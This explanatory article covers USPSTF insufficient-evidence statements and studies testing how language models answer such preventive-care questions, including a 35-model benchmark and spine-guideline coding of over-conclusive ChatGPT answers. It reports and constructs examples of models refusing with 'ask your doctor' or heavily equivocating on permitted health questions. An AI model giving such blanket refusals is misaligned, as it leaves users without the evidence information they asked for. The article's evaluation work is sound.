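# How language models answer questions about medical interventions with insufficient evidence

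## What an insufficient-evidence statement says, and how a model can answer it

In a clinical guideline, a panel of experts reviews the research on a medical question and advises doctors what to do. Sometimes the research cannot settle the question, and the panel issues an insufficient-evidence statement, which advises neither for nor against the intervention. Patients and doctors now put the same questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which generate text from patterns in a very large body of writing. Researchers have begun to check how these models answer when the panel gave no advice. Judging the answers requires understanding what the panel claimed, because "the evidence is insufficient" is a more specific claim than it sounds.

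The best-known source of such statements is the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that reviews evidence on screening tests, counselling and other preventive care. Its advice applies to people with no signs or symptoms of the condition in question. US insurers must cover a service free of charge if the panel gives it one of its two top grades.

### The five categories

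The USPSTF defines four letter grades and the I statement in its procedure manual. "Net benefit" means the benefits minus the harms, as the panel judges them.

| Category | What the Task Force has concluded | Official practice advice |
|---|---|---|
| A | High certainty of a substantial net benefit | Offer or provide the service |
| B | High certainty of a moderate net benefit, or moderate certainty of a moderate to substantial one | Offer or provide the service |
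| C | At least moderate certainty of a small net benefit | Offer or provide it to selected patients, depending on their circumstances |
| D | Moderate or high certainty that there is no net benefit, or that harms outweigh benefits | Discourage its use |
| I statement | Evidence is lacking, poor or conflicting, so nobody can determine the balance of benefits and harms | Read the statement's clinical considerations; if offering the service, make sure patients understand the uncertainty |

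The panel bases the letter on how large the net benefit is and how certain it is of that estimate. When certainty is high or moderate, the grade depends mostly on the size of the benefit. When certainty is low, the panel issues an I statement, whatever the early studies suggest.

D and C grades are both findings about the service. A D means the panel knows enough to say that the service does no good on balance, or does harm. A C means that the service helps a little, so the doctor should choose the patients who stand to gain. An I statement is a finding about the research, and the service might have earned an A or a D had better studies existed.

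Screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling in the body's main artery that an ultrasound scan can detect, has different grades for different groups of patients. The National Academies' *Closing Evidence Gaps in Clinical Prevention* (2022) reports a C for men aged 65 to 75 who have never smoked, a D for women who have never smoked and have no family history of the condition, and an I, for insufficient evidence, for women aged 65 to 75 who have smoked. A doctor can tell a woman in the second group that routine screening would probably not benefit her, but cannot tell a woman in the third group whether it probably would or would not.

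Older documents distinguish less clearly between an I statement and a C grade. In the USPSTF's *Standard Recommendation Language*, from 2004, an I meant that the evidence was insufficient "to recommend for or against" routine provision, and a C also made no recommendation either way. Training data that span decades of medical writing probably include both the old and current meanings of C.

### A weak recommendation and no recommendation

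In *Update on the Methods of the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*, Petitti, Teutsch and colleagues (2009) report that clinicians objected to the "I recommendation", issued when evidence was insufficient, because a statement neither for nor against a service is not a recommendation. Some called it "worse than useless". In 2005 the Task Force held a workshop on the problem and considered whether to "nuance the I" by attaching a suggestion for or against the service even when evidence fell short. It decided not to, because a suggestion in favour would have led clinicians to routinely offer a service without even moderate certainty that it did more good than harm, and the panel works on the principle of avoiding overall harm. Instead, it renamed the "I recommendation" an "I statement".

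GRADE, a widely used method for rating evidence and writing recommendations, had no counterpart to the I statement when Petitti and colleagues described it. Every topic received a strong or weak recommendation, either for or against. They suggested that this was because a sick patient needs some decision about treatment, and a panel that declines to advise leaves the doctor to make it without guidance, whereas prevention is an extra offered to healthy people and it is acceptable not to offer it.

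That is a reasonable defence of the I statement for a doctor deciding what to bring up at a check-up. It works less well for someone who has already asked a chatbot about the test and must decide whether to have it. But it does show how weak advice differs from no advice. A weak recommendation is advice for or against an intervention, with the caveat that the case is not overwhelming. An insufficient-evidence statement gives no advice either way, so an answer that turns it into "you may want to consider it" adds advice that the statement did not contain.

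Specialty societies make the same distinction with other labels. Guideline Central's *Diagnosis And Treatment Of Low Back Pain* (2020) reproduces the statements and letter grades from the 2020 low back pain guideline of the North American Spine Society (NASS). Statements graded A are worded as "recommended", those graded B as "suggested", and those graded C as "may be considered". An I means that the evidence is either insufficient or conflicting. The guideline rates the evidence as insufficient for anticonvulsants, lidocaine patches and vitamin D as treatments for back pain, and as conflicting for cognitive behavioural therapy to relieve depression or anxiety in people with back pain.

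Readers used to the Task Force's grades can easily misread these letters. NASS uses no D in that guideline. Its advice against antidepressants carries an A, because the letter shows how well the evidence supports the statement, while the wording shows whether the advice is for or against. The guideline also includes an ungraded consensus statement, which gives the work group's opinion that advanced imaging may be justified for severe pain that has resisted treatment. For some questions in spine care, a panel finds no adequate study and so has nothing to grade.

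The Task Force uses the single letter I whether studies are missing, weak or contradictory, and in all three cases it makes no recommendation. A good answer could tell the user which case applies.

The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons (AAOS) has used two similar-sounding labels, "limited" for recommendations where it gives advice based on thin evidence, and "inconclusive" for those where it gives no advice. Any test that pools the two therefore combines cases in which the AAOS gave weak advice with cases in which it gave none.

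All these labels are based on two scales that people often confuse. Quality of evidence is how much confidence the underlying studies allow, and strength of recommendation is how firmly the panel advises an action. The NASS work group handled the two at separate stages. Members first assigned levels of evidence to the studies and then met to formulate the recommendations (Kreiner, Matz and colleagues, 2020, *Guideline summary review*). Under GRADE, the strength of a recommendation can also depend on factors other than the studies, including the burden and cost of a therapy and what an average patient would want.

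The strength of a recommendation can therefore differ from the strength of the evidence behind it. The Task Force gives a C when it is highly certain that a benefit is small, so the evidence is good but the advice is mild. A panel may also advise firmly on poor evidence if the disease is deadly and the remedy is cheap and safe. A model that answers "the evidence is limited, but you should consider it" rates the evidence as low but still makes a recommendation, which an I statement does not do.

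### How common the category is

By one count, 58 of the 142 recommendations on the Task Force's list in May 2025 were I statements, or about 41%. The exact share depends on whether one counts recommendations or topics, because one topic can carry several recommendations. Aaron Carroll, who heads the health research organisation AcademyHealth, said the panel covers 92 topics, as reported by Luhby (2026) in *RFK Jr. wants to add specialists to preventive care panel*. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force* gives the example of colorectal cancer screening, which is graded B from age 45 to 49, A from 50 to 75, and C after that. I statements are common by any sensible count, so a test of models that left them out would skip a large part of what the Task Force has published.

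The list has probably changed little since, mainly because the panel was mostly inactive. In April 2026 Luhby reported that it had not met for more than a year and could not advance the recommendations under review. In September the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named eight new members, according to KSL's *Health Secretary Kennedy adds 8 new members to key health committee*. The panel met again on 19 and 20 November, and The Cancer Letter's *USPSTF convenes first meeting in over a year* (2026) puts the gap in its deliberations at more than 18 months. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) lists three drafts from the previous panel on the agenda, on cervical cancer screening, unhealthy alcohol use and perinatal depression. Even if all three became final with new grades, the 41% share would not change much.

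The Task Force's standing has changed more than its list. AcademyHealth cites a Washington Post report that some members accused health department officials of editing the cervical cancer recommendation, and one member warned that political edits could make the Task Force seem less independent. This does not affect a study that compared models with the May 2025 list. Researchers who later use the Task Force's recommendations as an answer key will have to say which version they used.

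### Six answers to one question

Suppose a healthy 45-year-old asks a chatbot whether to have a vitamin D test. The USPSTF's *Screening for Vitamin D Deficiency in Adults* (2021) gives screening an I statement, as the panel did in 2014. The statement covers adults who live in the community, are not pregnant, and have no symptoms of deficiency and no condition that calls for vitamin D treatment.

The USPSTF's full statement reports 26 randomised trials of treatment in people with low vitamin D levels, and some of the results could support a D grade. Eight trials, with 2,006 participants, showed no difference in deaths when pooled (relative risk 1.13, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 3.28). Six trials showed no difference in fractures, and five showed no difference in new cases of diabetes. But the results on falls were inconsistent: treatment seemed to reduce the number of falls, though not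 clearly the number of people who fell. The panel judged the evidence inadequate for several other outcomes, including cardiovascular disease and depression, and found no studies that directly tested screening.

Deficiency also has no agreed definition, which is a more basic problem. The cutoff below which trials counted people as deficient ranged from 20 to 31.2 nanograms per millilitre, and laboratory tests can read too high or too low. The National Academies attribute some other I statements to the same lack of a shared definition among researchers and clinicians. Given these uncertainties, the panel could not conclude either that screening works or that it has no benefit.

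The six answers below are constructed for illustration. No model produced them.

| Answer type | Constructed answer | Faithful to the I statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't give medical advice. Please ask your doctor about this test." | Does not contradict it, but leaves it out |
| Equivocation | "It depends. Diet, age and time in the sun all affect vitamin D, so you may want to read more about it." | Does not contradict it, but leaves it out |
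| Accurate report of the evidence gap | "The US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against this test in adults without symptoms. No study has directly tested whether screening helps, and there is no agreed level that counts as low. If you have bone pain or muscle weakness, this doesn't apply to you, and you should see a doctor." | Yes |
| Endorsement | "Yes, get it checked. Low vitamin D is common, and a simple blood test will tell you whether you need a supplement." | No |
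| Advice against | "No, skip it. Trials found that treating low vitamin D doesn't prevent deaths or fractures, so you'd gain nothing." | No |
| Firm rule | "Adults should have their vitamin D level checked every year." | No |

The endorsement and the advice against screening are both wrong because they imply a balance of benefits and harms that the Task Force said nobody could determine. The advice against screening is easier to mistake for a correct answer because its claim about the trials is true, though incomplete. A respectable body, the American Society for Clinical Pathology, also recommends against screening the general population. But the model's advice is equivalent to a D grade, and the Task Force issued an I statement.

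The firm rule is also an endorsement, but it leaves out the individual and adds a yearly interval. A rule against the test ("healthy adults should not have this test") would be just as unfaithful. A single answer can belong to two types because some types describe the direction of the advice and others describe its wording.

Refusal and equivocation are harder to judge. Neither constructed answer contains anything false, but both lack the information that separates this question from others. A model that answers "ask your doctor" about vitamin D could give the same reply about colorectal cancer screening at 55, which the Task Force grades A and where the sensible answer is yes. The user can't tell from the reply which situation applies. Refusal is safe in that it recommends nothing unproven, and some developers may reasonably prefer it, but it should not count as a report of the evidence.

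The accurate report may be no more use to the 45-year-old, who wanted a yes or a no. Clinicians had long made the same complaint, and after the workshop the Task Force responded by deciding to collect four kinds of information whenever evidence was insufficient. Petitti and colleagues list them as the suffering from the condition that prevention might avert, the possible harm of the intervention, the time and money it requires, and what doctors currently do.

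The paper's example is skin cancer screening, which had an I statement at the time. A doctor might decide against routine skin checks because they take time that could be spent talking about smoking. The same doctor might decide in favour for a patient with heavy lifetime sun exposure, such as someone living in Arizona. Neither choice contradicts the statement, because it gives no general rule, and the facts that accompany it help the doctor decide in a particular case.

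For vitamin D, those facts are fairly useful. About 5% of Americans aged one year or older have blood levels below 12 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL), and another 18% have levels between 12 and 19. Oral treatment does not generally seem to cause serious harm, and toxicity typically appears only at blood levels above 150 ng/mL. The more likely harm from a test is a misleading result, which could lead someone who isn't deficient to take pills or falsely reassure someone who is. Given this information, it could be reasonable for someone who hates taking pills to decline the test, or for someone who gets little sun and has a poor diet to ask for it.

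A faithful answer may therefore include advice. The Task Force's practice advice allows doctors to offer the service if their patients understand the uncertainty. An answer that reported that the evidence is insufficient and then leaned one way for reasons particular to the user would, on a fair reading, still be faithful. Some I statements also come with firm advice on a related matter. The USPSTF's *Screening for Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* makes no recommendation on screening people of 65 and over who have no recognised symptoms, but it also tells clinicians to stay alert to early signs such as memory problems. A model that passed on both parts would be giving the user an instruction from the guideline to act on.

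## Language models tested on every USPSTF recommendation

Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) ran the widest test of this problem so far in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*. They asked 35 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI about all 142 recommendations that were on the Task Force's website in May 2025, and checked whether the models' advice agreed with the Task Force's. Earlier studies of preventive care covered only one or two topics, such as colorectal or lung cancer screening, and mostly tested ChatGPT.

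The paper concludes that newer models agree with the Task Force far more often than older ones, and that the remaining disagreement comes mainly from models avoiding definite statements. The results support the first conclusion well but the second much less, because most of the disagreement concerns I statements, in which the Task Force made no definite recommendation, so there was none for a model to avoid.

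### How the questions were made

The 142 recommendations cover 90 topics. For each one, Johnson and Gaissmaier gave the topic and the population to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had it write a question from someone in that population. For aneurysm screening in men aged 65 to 75 who have smoked, for example, a 70-year-old who has smoked might ask whether he should have the scan. Using a model to write the questions kept the researchers from slanting the wording themselves.

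They then added a disclaimer to each question, saying that the user wanted only "non-binding, hypothetical advice", would consult other information, and would make the final decision alone. The paper doesn't explain why, but the disclaimer presumably discouraged models from refusing to answer. It may also have encouraged vague answers, a possibility Johnson and Gaissmaier later tested by removing the disclaimer.

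In every question, the user asked whether to have or do something, never what the evidence showed. Most people would probably ask this way, but it makes I statements harder for a model, because the answer has to include that the evidence is insufficient when the user has asked for a decision.

The first wave of tests ran in late spring and early summer 2025 and collected 3,976 answers from 28 models. The second ran a year later and collected 1,420 answers from 10 models. Three models were tested in both waves, so the total is 35. Each model answered each question once. In the first wave, the researchers also repeated the experiment with the models' temperature set to zero, and the results were similar. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words.

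### What the kappa values measure

Johnson and Gaissmaier used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, instead of human raters. They gave it each answer together with the official recommendation, and it classified whether the two matched. They ran this rating twice and treated the runs as two raters. Their main results include only the 3,756 answers in wave 1 and 1,375 in wave 2 that both runs rated the same way. Using either run alone made little difference to the results.

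They report high agreement between the runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 in wave 1 and 0.94 in wave 2. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In wave 1, the runs agreed on 94.5% of answers. Two raters who each said "match" at random 55% of the time would agree on about 50.5%. The formula gives (0.945 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.89.

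Kappa here measures only how repeatable GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts were, because the same model read the same text twice under the same instructions. A high kappa between two doctors coding independently would also be some evidence that they understood the coding rule the same way. If GPT-4.1-mini tends to accept "ask your doctor" as a match for an A, or to reject an answer that reports the evidence gap and then adds some general tips, it will probably do so in both runs, and kappa will stay high.

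Checking whether the verdicts were right would require people to code at least a sample of answers. Johnson and Gaissmaier acknowledge that LLM raters may differ from human experts, but say that they lacked the resources to recruit experts for thousands of answers and that experts also make mistakes and have biases. Those points are fair, but a few hundred hand-coded answers would have helped a lot, especially if many had been about I statements.

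GPT-4.1-mini was one of the models in wave 1, so it rated its own answers as well as the others'. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, as its answers matched 57.9% of the time, close to the median of 56.8%. Johnson and Gaissmaier disclose that Johnson had received in-kind support through an OpenAI programme for researchers, but a Google model came first in wave 1 and an Anthropic model came first in wave 2.

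### Concordance overall and by grade

In wave 1, 55.1% of answers matched the Task Force. The best model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 66.9%, and the worst, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, scored 45.2%. In wave 2, 67.7% of answers matched. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 87.8%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81.3%, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored lowest at 50.4%.

The rise in the overall rate exaggerates the progress, because the two waves tested different sets of models. Wave 1 tested a broad range, including small and old models, while wave 2 tested only a selection of each company's stronger ones. The three models in both waves scored about the same each time: GPT-4.1 went from 59.4% to 60.4%, Llama 4 Maverick from 57.6% to 55.6%, and Llama 4 Scout from 49.6% to 50.4%. This suggests that the test did not get easier. The best score still rose by 21 percentage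 points in a year.

The results by grade are more revealing.

| Category | Recommendations | Concordance, wave 1 | Concordance, wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 84.8% | 93.3% |
| B | 40 | 72.9% | 83.9% |
| C | 8 | 91.8% | 94.9% |
| D | 22 | 61.7% | 82.7% |
| I statement | 58 | 28.3% | 40.7% |

Models did worst on I statements in both waves, by more than 30 percentage points. The older models also had trouble with grade D recommendations, which advise against a service. The wave 2 models mostly got those right, but they still failed on I statements more than half the time.

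The 40.7% is an average over ten models, and the leading models in mid-2026 must have done considerably better, at least by the LLM rater's standard. Claude Opus 4.8 had 122 confirmed matches out of 142 questions. Even if the other 20 questions, including three on which the rater's two runs disagreed, were all about I statements, it would still have matched 38 of the 58 I statement questions, or about two thirds. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.5 matched at least half.

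Johnson and Gaissmaier also break the results down by field of medicine and type of service. Concordance was high for cancer (73.5%, then 83.2%) and infectious diseases (78.7%, then 83.6%), and low for questions about children (22.1%, then 36.5%). They suggest that evaluators concentrate on the fields where models did well.

Some of these rates are based on very few questions. The highest, 92.9% for perinatal care in wave 1, comes from 28 answers by 28 models, so it covers a single recommendation. The 17.9% rate for "Development and behavior" covers two by the same calculation. Recommendations that combined counselling, medication and screening had the lowest rate of any type of service, with one match in 112 answers to what were apparently four recommendations. Johnson and Gaissmaier infer that models may need expert fine-tuning to handle such complex cases.

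A simpler explanation is that these four recommendations are mostly or entirely I statements. Average concordance was at least 61.7% for every grade from A to D, so four recommendations with a combined rate of 1% are unlikely to include many with those grades. This is a guess, because the paper's main text doesn't split these categories by grade. If it is right, the difficulty has less to do with complexity than with reporting that the evidence is insufficient, and a ranking of medical fields by concordance partly reflects how many I statements each field contains.

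### Why hedged answers match grade C

Models did best on C recommendations. This seems odd at first, because a C recommendation requires judgement in the individual case, which sounds harder to reproduce than a yes or no.

The wording of a real C recommendation explains most of it. For men who have never smoked, the USPSTF gives aneurysm screening a C and asks doctor and patient to weigh the benefits and harms in light of the man's medical history, family history and other risk factors. For men who have smoked, it gives a B and simply recommends a single ultrasound scan.

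For comparison, Johnson and Gaissmaier reproduce an answer from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. A simulated pregnant user had asked whether she should receive counselling to support breastfeeding, which the Task Force grades B. The model listed several possible benefits and described the kinds of help available. It then wrote that the decision was personal and might depend on her knowledge, goals and available time, and that she should talk to her healthcare provider.

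The LLM rater counted this answer as a match for the B grade because it was broadly favourable. Johnson and Gaissmaier point out that the passages about personal goals and the provider's guidance would also suit a C. A model can say of almost any service that it may help, that it depends on the person, and that they should ask their doctor, which is roughly what the Task Force says when it gives a C.

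The high rate for C is therefore weak evidence that models know the net benefit is small. A model that knew none of the grades would also do well on those eight recommendations if it hedged every time. Aneurysm screening would be a better test because its grade differs between groups. A model that knew the guidance would give firmer advice to a man who has smoked than to one who never has, and would tell a woman who has smoked that the evidence is insufficient. Pooled rates don't show whether any model did this.

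The same hedging is inaccurate for I statements. "It may help, so decide with your doctor" implies that the service is a reasonable option with some known benefit, which an I statement does not. Neither gives the user a yes or no, but only the I statement gives lack of evidence as the reason. A rater comparing the hedge with the official text would have good reason to mark it as a mismatch.

### The four-category content analysis

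To find out why answers diverged from the guidance, Johnson and Gaissmaier had GPT-4.1-mini sort all the answers again into four categories. The categories were recommending the service; recommending against it; equivocating or encouraging the user to seek more information or consult someone; and stating that there was too little information or evidence to make a recommendation. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the official recommendations in the same way.

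The third category is very broad. It includes answers that present conflicting views without choosing one, answers that make a fair case for the service and then suggest talking to a doctor, and presumably outright refusals with a referral. Johnson and Gaissmaier defend the grouping by arguing that the user is told in every case not to treat the model's output as final, but they concede that sending someone to find more information differs from presenting conflicting perspectives.

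The rater put 98.0% of answers in this category in wave 1 (3,824 of 3,902) and 84.7% in wave 2 (1,147 of 1,354). A referral did not automatically qualify an answer for the category. When a simulated pregnant user asked about syphilis screening, Claude Opus 4.8 answered yes, cited the Task Force's A grade, explained the danger to the baby and suggested discussing the details with her obstetric provider. The rater classed that as a recommendation because the decision to screen was already clear and the provider's role was to carry it out.

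The article's text doesn't report how many answers about I statements endorsed the service, advised against it, equivocated, or reported the evidence gap. The cross-tabulated counts are in heat maps and supplementary tables, and the two answers reproduced in full concern an A and a B recommendation.

In wave 1, the 28 models answered 1,624 questions about I statements. The two runs agreed on a category other than equivocation for only 78 answers and disagreed on another 74. Even if all 78 reported an evidence gap, they would make up less than 5% of the answers, or about 9% with the 74 added. When the same rater could choose only "match" or "no match", it passed 28.3% of answers on I statements. Most of the answers counted as consistent with an I statement in 2025 were therefore ones that the rater classified as equivocal when it had four categories.

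Many of those answers may have reported the gap in evidence and then told the user to see a doctor, so they fitted two categories and the rater had to choose one. Or the rater may have counted some vague answers as I statements because they made no recommendation, in which case even 28.3% is too high. Only reading the answers would show which was more common.

In wave 2, 207 answers were not classed as equivocation, and 580 questions were about I statements. At most, then, about 36% of the answers to those questions clearly reported the evidence gap, but this limit is too loose to be very useful. The true figure must be lower, since some of the 207 answers, like the one on syphilis, were recommendations.

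### Changing the prompt

The journal's reviewers asked whether other prompts would change the answers, so wave 2 added five. The baseline prompt was "zero-shot", meaning it gave no examples, and it included the disclaimer.

The simplest alternative dropped the disclaimer and sent only the question. An iterative prompt gave the model its first answer back and asked it to clarify or to give more definite information, as a user might in a longer conversation. A few-shot prompt contains examples for the model to follow. A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to reason step by step. A role-based prompt gives the model a persona, such as a doctor.

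For the last three approaches, Johnson and Gaissmaier had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT-5.5 each rewrite the baseline prompts, again to avoid writing the prompts themselves. This gave three versions of every question and 426 tests per model for each approach.

The numbers in the table below come from the paper, except the overall rates for the five alternatives, which are calculated from its figures for individual models.

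| Prompt | Answers classed as equivocation | Overall concordance | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with disclaimer | 84.7% | 67.7% | Claude Opus 4.8, 87.8% |
| No disclaimer | 50.8% | about 70% | GPT-5.5, 87.8% |
| Iterative | 64.7% | about 70% | Claude Opus 4.8, 90.7% |
| Few-shot | 98.1% | about 70% | GPT-5.5, 86.2% |
| Chain-of-thought | 72.3% | about 81% | GPT-5.5, 96.0% |
| Role-based | 68.8% | about 76% | Claude Opus 4.8, 89.2% |

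The top score was 87.8% both with and without the disclaimer, which the abstract reports as no change, but a different model earned it each time. Without the disclaimer, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.8% to 80.6%, while GPT-5.5 rose from 81.3% to 87.8%. GPT-4.1 gained more than ten points, and Llama 4 Scout lost seven. Removing one seemingly routine sentence can change a model's score by as much as the gap between first and second place.

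The models equivocated even more with few-shot prompts than at baseline, probably because the example answers hedged and the models copied the hedging, though the main text doesn't reproduce the examples. This lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by nine points.

Chain-of-thought prompts gave the highest concordance for all ten models. GPT-4.1, which was more than a year old by then, rose from 60.4% to 83.9%, higher than GPT-5.5 with the baseline prompt. Some of the overall improvement must have come from I statements. At baseline, mismatches on grades A to D made up only about 8% of all answers, so correcting all of them and changing nothing else would have raised overall concordance to about 76%. It reached 81%, so the models must have matched at least 55% or so of I statements, up from 40.7%. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.5 must have matched at least 87% of them.

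The reason step-by-step reasoning helps so much is less clear. If a model goes through the evidence before giving advice, its advice may better reflect how little evidence there is. But models also wrote these prompts, and if the rewritten versions included instructions to consider guidelines or the strength of the evidence, those instructions would account for part of the gain. An ordinary user who added "think step by step" to a question might not get the same benefit. Johnson and Gaissmaier suggest that someone who uses GPT-5.5 with chain-of-thought prompting will get information consistent with the Task Force about 95% of the time, but that figure comes from their own prompts and simulated users.

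### Naming the letter

In a separate task, Johnson and Gaissmaier described a service and a population and told each model to assign a grade of A, B, C, D or I on the Task Force's scale, without asking for advice.

Models did much better at this. In wave 1 they gave the official letter in 62.9% of tests, and the best model, GPT-4.1, did so in 85.9%. In wave 2 the overall rate was 79.7%, and GPT-5.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash tied for first at 94.4%. In both waves models were least accurate on recommendations whose official letter was I. The article's text doesn't list the letters they gave instead.

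Even so, the best models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each missed only eight of the 142 letters, so each correctly labelled at least 50 of the 58 I statements. On the advice questions, Gemini 3 Flash matched the Task Force only 75.9% of the time. The gap between labelling and advice is clearest for GPT-4.1, which in wave 1 named the right letter in 85.9% of tests but gave matching advice in 59.4%.

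Johnson and Gaissmaier attribute the difference to the form of the task. A model that must choose a letter cannot equivocate or send the user elsewhere, so it agrees with the panel more often. That is probably part of the explanation, but the prompt also names the scale, which indicates whose judgement to reproduce, and lists insufficient evidence as one of five permitted answers. Someone who asks "should I have this test?" provides neither the scale nor the list of answers. A model that answered by following the American Society for Clinical Pathology on vitamin D screening, for instance, would give defensible advice that does not match the Task Force's position.

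*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found a similar gap. Models identified the guideline content relevant to a medical conversation more often than they followed it in their replies. The highest adherence rate, GPT-5's 63.2%, was below the lowest detection rate, 71.1%. This benchmark did not use the Task Force's list, but its results make it less likely that the gap Johnson and Gaissmaier found was caused by their particular prompts.

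Some models showed the opposite pattern. NVIDIA's Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super gave matching advice in 59.4% of the wave 1 tests, among the better results, but named the right letter in only 33.8%. Answering "I" every time would have scored 40.8%. Some of its failures may have been replies that contained no letter, but the gap still makes it hard to conclude that matching advice shows knowledge of the guideline. A hedged answer can match just by being vaguely favourable about a service the panel recommends.

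### Whether avoidance explains the mismatches

Johnson and Gaissmaier conclude that "deviations result mainly from LLMs' avoidance of definitive statements", by which they mean that models qualify their advice so heavily that no clear recommendation remains. This surely happens, but the paper's figures suggest that it accounts for a minority of the mismatches.

I statements account for about 65% of the mismatches in wave 1, according to a rough estimate from the rates by grade. In that wave, 71.7% of answers on I statements were mismatches, which is about 41.6 of the 58 I statements for an average model. The same calculation gives 10.8 mismatches for B, 8.4 for D, 2.1 for A and 0.7 for C, for a total of 63.6. In wave 2, I statements account for about 34.4 of 46.0 mismatches, or three quarters.

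This arithmetic is approximate because the published rates exclude answers on which the rater's two runs disagreed, and those answers may not be spread evenly across the grades. The error is probably small, since the same weighting gives overall concordance of 55.2% in wave 1 and 67.6% in wave 2, close to the 55.1% and 67.7% the paper reports.

In most mismatches the panel had recommended nothing, so the model could not have been diluting a definite recommendation. Avoidance could be the cause for grades A, B and D, where the average model had about 21 mismatches in wave 1 and 11 in wave 2, out of 76 recommendations.

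The equivocation rates also suggest that avoiding definite statements was not the main cause of disagreement with the Task Force. In wave 1, nearly every answer was equivocal, including nearly all of those that matched, so equivocation can hardly explain why some answers matched and others didn't. The prompting experiment is stronger evidence. Models equivocated in 50.8% of answers without the disclaimer and in 98.1% with few-shot prompts, but overall concordance was about 70% in both cases.

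Less hedging may have improved the answers on some grades and worsened them on others, and these effects could cancel out. For example, a model that stops hedging might correctly advise against a D service but also endorse an unproven service that has an I statement. If so, more definite answers would not fix the category with the most mismatches. Readers cannot check this from the main text, which gives no rates by grade for the alternative prompts.

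A looser version of the explanation does cover I statements. "The evidence is insufficient" is itself a definite claim, and a model that answers "it depends, ask your doctor" has not made it. On this reading, models fail to give definite answers on I statements just as they do elsewhere. I think this is the most charitable reading of the paper's conclusion, and it may well be right for many of the answers. But it leads to different advice for developers, because training a model to be more decisive could turn a vague answer into a confident endorsement when the user needed a clear statement of what is unknown.

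### Limits of the test and what has followed it

Johnson and Gaissmaier list the lack of a human comparison as the study's first limitation, because many people hear of the Task Force's advice from a doctor, who may also depart from it. No doctors answered the same 142 questions, so the models' score of 40.7% on I statements does not establish that they are worse than doctors. Clinicians' old complaints about these statements suggest that doctors might not do well either.

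Another limit of the study is that its questions were simulated. Each one placed the user in the population the recommendation covers, which made it easier for the models to handle than most real conversations would be. Real users leave out their age, mention symptoms, ask two things at once or have already made up their minds.

Johnson and Gaissmaier changed their interpretation of the results during peer review. In the first version, which they submitted in November 2025 with only the wave 1 data, they concluded that the public still needed to be directed to authoritative sources. In the published version, they describe the newer models as promising sources of guidance but call for clinical validation before anyone relies on them. Better models account for much of this change. A reviewer also persuaded them that equivocation has merits, because it can encourage patients to learn more and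 keeps a chatbot from replacing a clinician. They had at first seen it only as a failure to give consistent advice.

That point applies well to a C recommendation and perhaps to many B recommendations. It is weaker for an A recommendation, where hesitation might put someone off a test that would help them. For an I statement, encouraging people to think it over is fine as long as the answer also gives them the main fact to think about.

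The newest models in the study date from spring 2026, and no one seems to have published a test of later models on the full list. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) uses a dataset that includes 122 claims from Task Force recommendations across all five categories, but it tests how models rate evidence, not what they advise.

*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent study of preventive advice, covered only services graded A or B, which excluded I statements. It gave seven models from 2025 a survey that 137 American primary care doctors had taken in 2017. The models had to decide which services to discuss with two hypothetical patients, in a long visit or in five spare minutes. Their rankings followed the doctors' closely, with an average correlation of 0.83.

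Doctors often gave low ratings to the chance that advice on diet, exercise and weight would come up in short visits, and the simulated doctors that the models played did so even more often. Only 38% of doctors rated this advice as likely or certain to come up, compared with 8.8% of the simulated doctors. Avnat and colleagues conclude that models reproduce prevailing clinical practice, including its blind spots. If this extends to services with an I statement, models would tend to recommend the ones doctors commonly offer, despite the insufficient evidence. The survey cannot test this because it included no services with an I statement.

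## Spine guidelines: clinicians' coding of over-conclusive answers

The automated test of the USPSTF list shows that models often fail on I statements, but it doesn't measure how often they fail by endorsing the service. Researchers in spine surgery had been counting that kind of error by hand since 2023. They compared ChatGPT's answers with guidelines from the North American Spine Society (NASS), which make no recommendation on many questions. They called an answer "over-conclusive" if it recommended something where the guideline did not.

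Most of these studies tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI has replaced both several times since, so the rates are out of date, and a patient today would get different answers. The coding is still worth examining closely because small differences in the rule determined which answers counted as wrong.

### The first version of the code

Planned spine surgery can cause blood clots in veins. Drugs can help prevent clots but may also cause bleeding around the spinal cord, so surgeons disagree about when to give them. In *Thromboembolic prophylaxis in spine surgery*, Duey, Nietsch and colleagues (2023) took 12 questions from the 2009 NASS guideline on the subject and put them to GPT-3.5 on 5 March 2023 and to GPT-4 on 7 April.

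The clinicians checked each answer against four codes. An answer was accurate if it did not contradict the guideline, and over-conclusive if it made a recommendation where the guideline made none. It was supplementary if it added relevant information, and incomplete if it left out relevant information from the guideline.

Under these definitions, an answer can be both accurate and over-conclusive. If NASS neither recommends nor opposes a drug, a model that recommends it has not, strictly speaking, contradicted NASS. A reader could object that "take this drug" does contradict "nobody can say whether to take this drug", and the definition doesn't settle the matter. Some answers counted as accurate could therefore contain advice that NASS never gave, and someone who sees only the accuracy rate may mistake it for the share of answers that were faithful to the guideline.

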